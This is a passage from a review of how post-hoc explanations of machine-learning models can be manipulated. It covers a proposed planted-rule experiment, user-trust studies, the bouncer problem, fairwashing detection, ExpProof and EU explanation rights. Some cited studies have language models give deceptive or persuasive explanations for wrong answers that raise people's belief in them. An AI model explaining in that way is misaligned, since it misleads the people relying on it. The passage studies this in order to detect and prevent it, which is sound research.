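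### An experiment that could settle it

Testing explanations by deleting words cannot settle which one is right, because deletion is itself a way of scoring words. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods and could make any of them rank first by changing the test. The method that scores words by deleting them ranked first when the test deleted words. A method that replaces words with likely alternatives ranked first when the test did the same, and the third ranked first under a test tailored to it.

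Planted rules avoid this problem, and combining them with word swaps would separate the two causes, though no published study appears to have done so. In the first half of the experiment, researchers would train a classifier in which one marker determines the label, then let an attacker swap any word except the marker. For each altered text, they would check that the swaps have barely changed the output probabilities and that exchanging the marker still reverses the label. If the explanation still shifts away from the marker, the explanation method is at fault.

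The second half would need a model whose reasoning researchers can change deliberately. Suppose a text contains two markers that both mean "positive", and a third token determines which one the model uses. Changing that token switches the marker in use but leaves the label the same, so a faithful explanation has to change. The researchers could confirm the switch by replacing each marker in turn with its opposite, since only the one in use should reverse the label.

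| | Explanation stays on the same marker | Explanation moves to the other marker |
|---|---|---|
| Model follows the same marker | Correct | Method at fault |
| Model follows the other marker | Method at fault | Correct |

Both halves should include controls for random swaps and for LIME's sampling noise, as well as several baselines for integrated gradients, since the baseline mattered so much for BERT. Comparing how often attacks succeed in the two halves would show whether a method's explanations respond to the model's reasoning or only to the edit.

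The result would hold only for the kind of rule the researchers planted. In real reviews, the evidence is spread over many words, and Bastings and colleagues found that a method's success with one marker did not predict its success with two. The experiment would therefore need several kinds of rules, including some that combine many weak clues. It would also need models much larger than BERT.

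## Evidence from users, audits and systems in use

A manipulated explanation does harm only if someone believes it. Three experiments have tested whether misleading explanations raise people's trust in a bad model or a wrong answer, but none used explanations produced by counterfactual search, integrated gradients or LIME.

### Whether misleading explanations win trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They also wrote three simplified descriptions of this model as lists of if-then rules. Each description matched the model's predictions in at least 97% of test cases,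 which is possible because other features can stand in for race and gender.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the descriptions. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
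| First description | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second description | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third description | Left out | Included | 88% |

The groups were very small. The first three percentages imply groups of 11, 10 and 10, which leaves 10 students for the last row, but no whole number out of 10 gives 88%, so an answer or two may be missing. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is still far too large to be due to chance, but the one between 70% and 88% could easily be.

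The students' written reasons confirm that race and gender decided whether they trusted the model. This makes the attacks on LIME more worrying, because they remove from the explanation the kind of feature that alarmed these students. However, the students saw a rule list, which describes a whole model, whereas LIME describes one prediction. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore several descriptions of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

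*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment with 1,192 people. Each person rated how likely each of 20 statements was to be true, saw an AI system's verdict on it and could then revise the rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older language model. Wrong verdicts with reasons changed beliefs more than wrong verdicts alone, and more than correct verdicts with reasons. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive.

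The comparison with honest explanations is less reliable than the sample size suggests. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation labelled "honest" says that an aircraft's black box is black, and the one labelled "deceptive" says that it is bright orange, which is correct. If other trivia items were also mislabelled, some "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were true. This mistake does not affect the other half of the experiment, which used news headlines.

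Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, compared more than 200 people's trust in correct answers with their trust in wrong answers that a language model defended persuasively. The participants trusted both almost equally. The most effective explanations resembled an expert's, with statistics or citations, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. Some took the form of counterfactuals or feature attributions, but the language model wrote these as ordinary text instead of calculating them. People were most vulnerable on hard tasks, where they may fail to recognise a wrong answer however the system explains it. The persuasive wording may therefore explain only part of their trust in wrong answers.

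*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) cites a report that researchers had hardly studied how attacks affect users' trust. No published experiment appears to have presented people with manipulated output from counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients or LIME. Mia and Pritom cite a study in which people relied more on a model's accuracy than on its explanations. If that is typical, people may not question a false explanation of an accurate model, but the explanation may also change fewer of their decisions.

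### Why one applicant cannot expose a false explanation

Even a person who doubts an explanation may have no way to test it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes.

A company can automate this lie. It makes its real decision, builds a second model that ignores the forbidden features but gives this customer the same answer, and then explains the second model. Suppose a bank refuses a 65-year-old with an income of £30,000 because of their age. The bank can say that it requires an income of £35,000. The customer can check only that the stated income is correct and that the stated rule leads to a refusal.

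Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no single explanation can expose this trick. The bank also has many second models to choose from. Exactly half of all yes-or-no models that ignore the forbidden features give the answer it needs, because reversing every answer of a model that would approve the customer produces one that would refuse. Unlike the attacks on LIME, the trick leaves the real model unchanged. The bank applies the explanation method to the second model instead, so the method itself can work perfectly.

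A second customer can show that the bank's stated rule is false, for example if the bank approves a 40-year-old who also earns £30,000 and is otherwise identical to the first. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often such contradictions occur, using 30 small neural networks trained on German Credit. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status combined. Giving an applicant another person's values for all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while changing only sex and marital status did so in 0.27%.

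If a fraction p of pairs reveals a contradiction, the chance of finding at least one in n pairs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Reaching 99% takes about 107 pairs when all four features change and about 1,700 when only sex and marital status do. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those are the numbers for 99.9%.

A regulator could submit that many invented applications, but an ordinary applicant could not, and a company can limit how many queries it accepts. Nobody had designed the networks in this test to discriminate. A model that decided by race alone, like some of those built to fool LIME, would be much easier to detect, because a single pair of applications that differed only in race could expose it.

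Customers could also pool the explanations they receive and check them against each other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) found in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this may take an impractically large number of queries when a model has many features. This is mainly because a local explanation applies only near one person, so a contradiction can appear only if someone else falls within the same region. If each explanation covers a tenth of the range of every feature, it covers a tenth of all possible inputs when there is one feature and one ten-billionth when there are ten.

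### When the two sides want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company can serve its own interests without lying, by choosing whichever correctly calculated explanation suits it best. A bank has a reason to do this when it refuses an applicant, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. By contrast, a company that builds a diagnostic tool and the doctors who use it both want helpful explanations.

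Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data set, so a bank would have many to choose from. The available explanations also depend on the model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for an ensemble of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. On a breast-cancer data set, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature and a random forest had none, although the two models were about equally accurate. A bank that preferred not to give simple advice could choose the random forest and defend the choice on technical grounds.

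Bordt and colleagues also question the comparison with human explanations. People come to trust an adviser whose explanations prove right over the years, and the adviser has a reason to protect that trust. A refused applicant may never deal with the bank again, so the bank has much less reason to protect the applicant's trust.

They conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. Checking an explanation requires queries anyway, and the examiner can put the same queries to better use. If two applicants differ only in sex and get different decisions, that is evidence of discrimination, whatever explanation the bank gives.

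This argument is strong for auditors but weaker for applicants, who cannot query the model and may still want to know how to get a loan. Direct tests also have gaps, since changing an applicant's recorded sex will not reveal a model that uses some other feature as a stand-in for sex. Bordt and colleagues accept that more research is needed on what auditors can learn from queries.

The standard procedures that Hinns and colleagues recommend would reduce the bank's freedom. Bordt and colleagues point out that nobody can show that one method is the correct one, but a fixed rule would still constrain the bank. The bank's choice of model is harder to regulate, because the bank can always cite a legitimate reason.

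### Looking for dishonest summaries

A company might give an auditor a simple model, such as a decision tree, as a summary of its complicated one, instead of explaining single decisions. Researchers call it "fairwashing" when an explanation makes an unfair model look fair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a dishonest summary built for one group of people can also justify later decisions about others. Such summaries also worked for other models, which makes fairwashing harder to detect.

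In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) look for evidence in the summary's mistakes. If the real model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a dishonest summary could refuse ten of the approved men and approve ten of the refused women. It would then agree with the real model in 90% of cases and show a 50% approval rate for both groups. But its mistakes would all be refusals for men and approvals for women. Their test, FRAUD-Detect, measures how much the pattern of mistakes differs between the groups and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

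The threshold is hard to set because even honest summaries make an unfair model look fairer. If a summary matches 95% of the real approvals and 95% of the real refusals in both groups, a gap of 20 percentage points between their approval rates shrinks to 18. The test has to tolerate some honest error, which a dishonest company can exploit.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested how much unfairness a company could hide if it knew about FRAUD-Detect. On COMPAS, one model had a gap of 21.4 points between the groups. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a summary with no gap and escape detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest gap it could show to 10.7 points, so it could still hide half of the unfairness. The researchers nevertheless describe the test as robust to an informed company.

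The test also needs the real model's decisions and each person's group. An auditor who has both can calculate the real gap without any summary, much as Bordt and colleagues recommend. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence that the company tried to mislead.

Detection also depends on how a company cheats. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested a method that checks for inconsistencies to detect when a company has altered its model's answers to pass an audit. On the Adult data, the chance of detection was 57% when the company shifted scores and 80% when it flipped answers at random.

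### Proving that LIME ran correctly

Cryptography can rule out some forms of cheating without revealing the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that lets a bank prove to a customer that it ran LIME correctly:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It also commits to a secret random number.
2. The customer submits an application and a second random number. The software combines the two numbers and uses the result to draw LIME's altered copies.
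3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment.

The commitment prevents the bank from making decisions with one model and explaining another. The shared random number stops it from rerunning LIME until sampling noise produces a convenient explanation. The proof shows only that LIME's coefficients are close enough to the best possible fit, because checking this is faster than repeating the fitting procedure.

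For neural networks with only two layers of 16 units, creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The software generated 300 altered copies of the input for each explanation, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. Yadav and colleagues did not test language models, which are much larger.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an owner can train a model to make biased decisions with explanations that look harmless, commit to it and then produce a valid proof that LIME ran correctly. ExpProof assumes that the model's architecture is public, which might expose a separate detector for the altered inputs that LIME generates, but not the Makrut attack.

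Yadav and colleagues suggest closing this gap with cryptographic proofs of training. Such a proof could show that the owner followed a declared training procedure, but the training data could still be biased. ExpProof also covers only LIME. A similar proof for counterfactual searches could require each search to start from the applicant's own data, which would stop a lender from secretly adding a shift for men.

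### Security tools and systems in use

Security software is a natural place to look for attacks on explanations because its users already face determined opponents. Mia and Pritom tested six published attacks on SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, using four cybersecurity data sets. They did not test counterfactual explanations.

Four of the attacks try to hide a chosen feature, and Mia and Pritom judge all four highly effective. Two of these are the two-rule classifier and Makrut. The third swaps the scores of neighbouring cases, and on the phishing data it moved the protected feature from second place in SHAP's ranking to last. The fourth alters the background data that SHAP uses for comparison and leaves the model unchanged.

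The other two attacks alter an input to change its explanation, and they mostly failed. For integrated gradients, Mia and Pritom tried 50 inputs from each data set. They counted an attack as successful if the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came very close to the attacker's target. The attack never succeeded on three of the data sets, and it succeeded on four of the 50 inputs from the online shops. Each set of 50 inputs took between 1.9 and 22 hours. In the one success they describe in detail, the new explanation still had a rank correlation of 0.975 with the old one, and the attack had given the shop's web address a fractional number of characters, which is impossible.

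This failure does not prove that integrated gradients is safe on such data. The attack's developers published no code, so Mia and Pritom had to write their own version. The original paper reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on Android malware.

A phisher can change a website but not the model that classifies it, and the attacks that need only a changed input failed. The successful attacks require control over the model, its outputs or the data used to produce the explanation. A company that uses security software has little reason to hide a feature from its own analysts, but a dishonest supplier or an intruder might have one.

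All of these were laboratory tests, as was the Android backdoor that Noppel built. There appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately manipulating counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients or LIME in a deployed system. The closest case is Facebook's button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study by Andreou and colleagues that found these explanations incomplete and potentially misleading. The study did not show that Facebook intended to deceive anyone.

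The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their models, and a successful attack would leave the person who received the explanation with no reason to complain.

### Legal rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues wrote that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what that phrase means.

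In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might meet this requirement by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

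The word "actually" in the ruling should rule out the bouncer's trick, since a bank that explains an invented model is not describing the procedure it applied. The ruling is harder to apply to subtler attacks. When a network is built so that the search misses easier changes, the advice the search does find is still true, because the recommended change would lead to approval. That change is larger than necessary, but the ruling does not require companies to find the smallest sufficient one.

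Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made using high-risk AI systems. People can demand one from whoever used the system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers areas such as credit scoring, hiring and education, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

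Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, without changing the date of Article 86. The right covers only high-risk systems, so if those rules are postponed, it is doubtful that people can use the right before the rules take effect.

Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires explanations to resist manipulation. Article 15 of the AI Act does require high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs, including through poisoned data and adversarial inputs. It does not mention explanations, though a court might treat an explanation the system produces as an output. Even then, the requirement would not apply to an owner who manipulates its own model, because it is not an unauthorised outsider.
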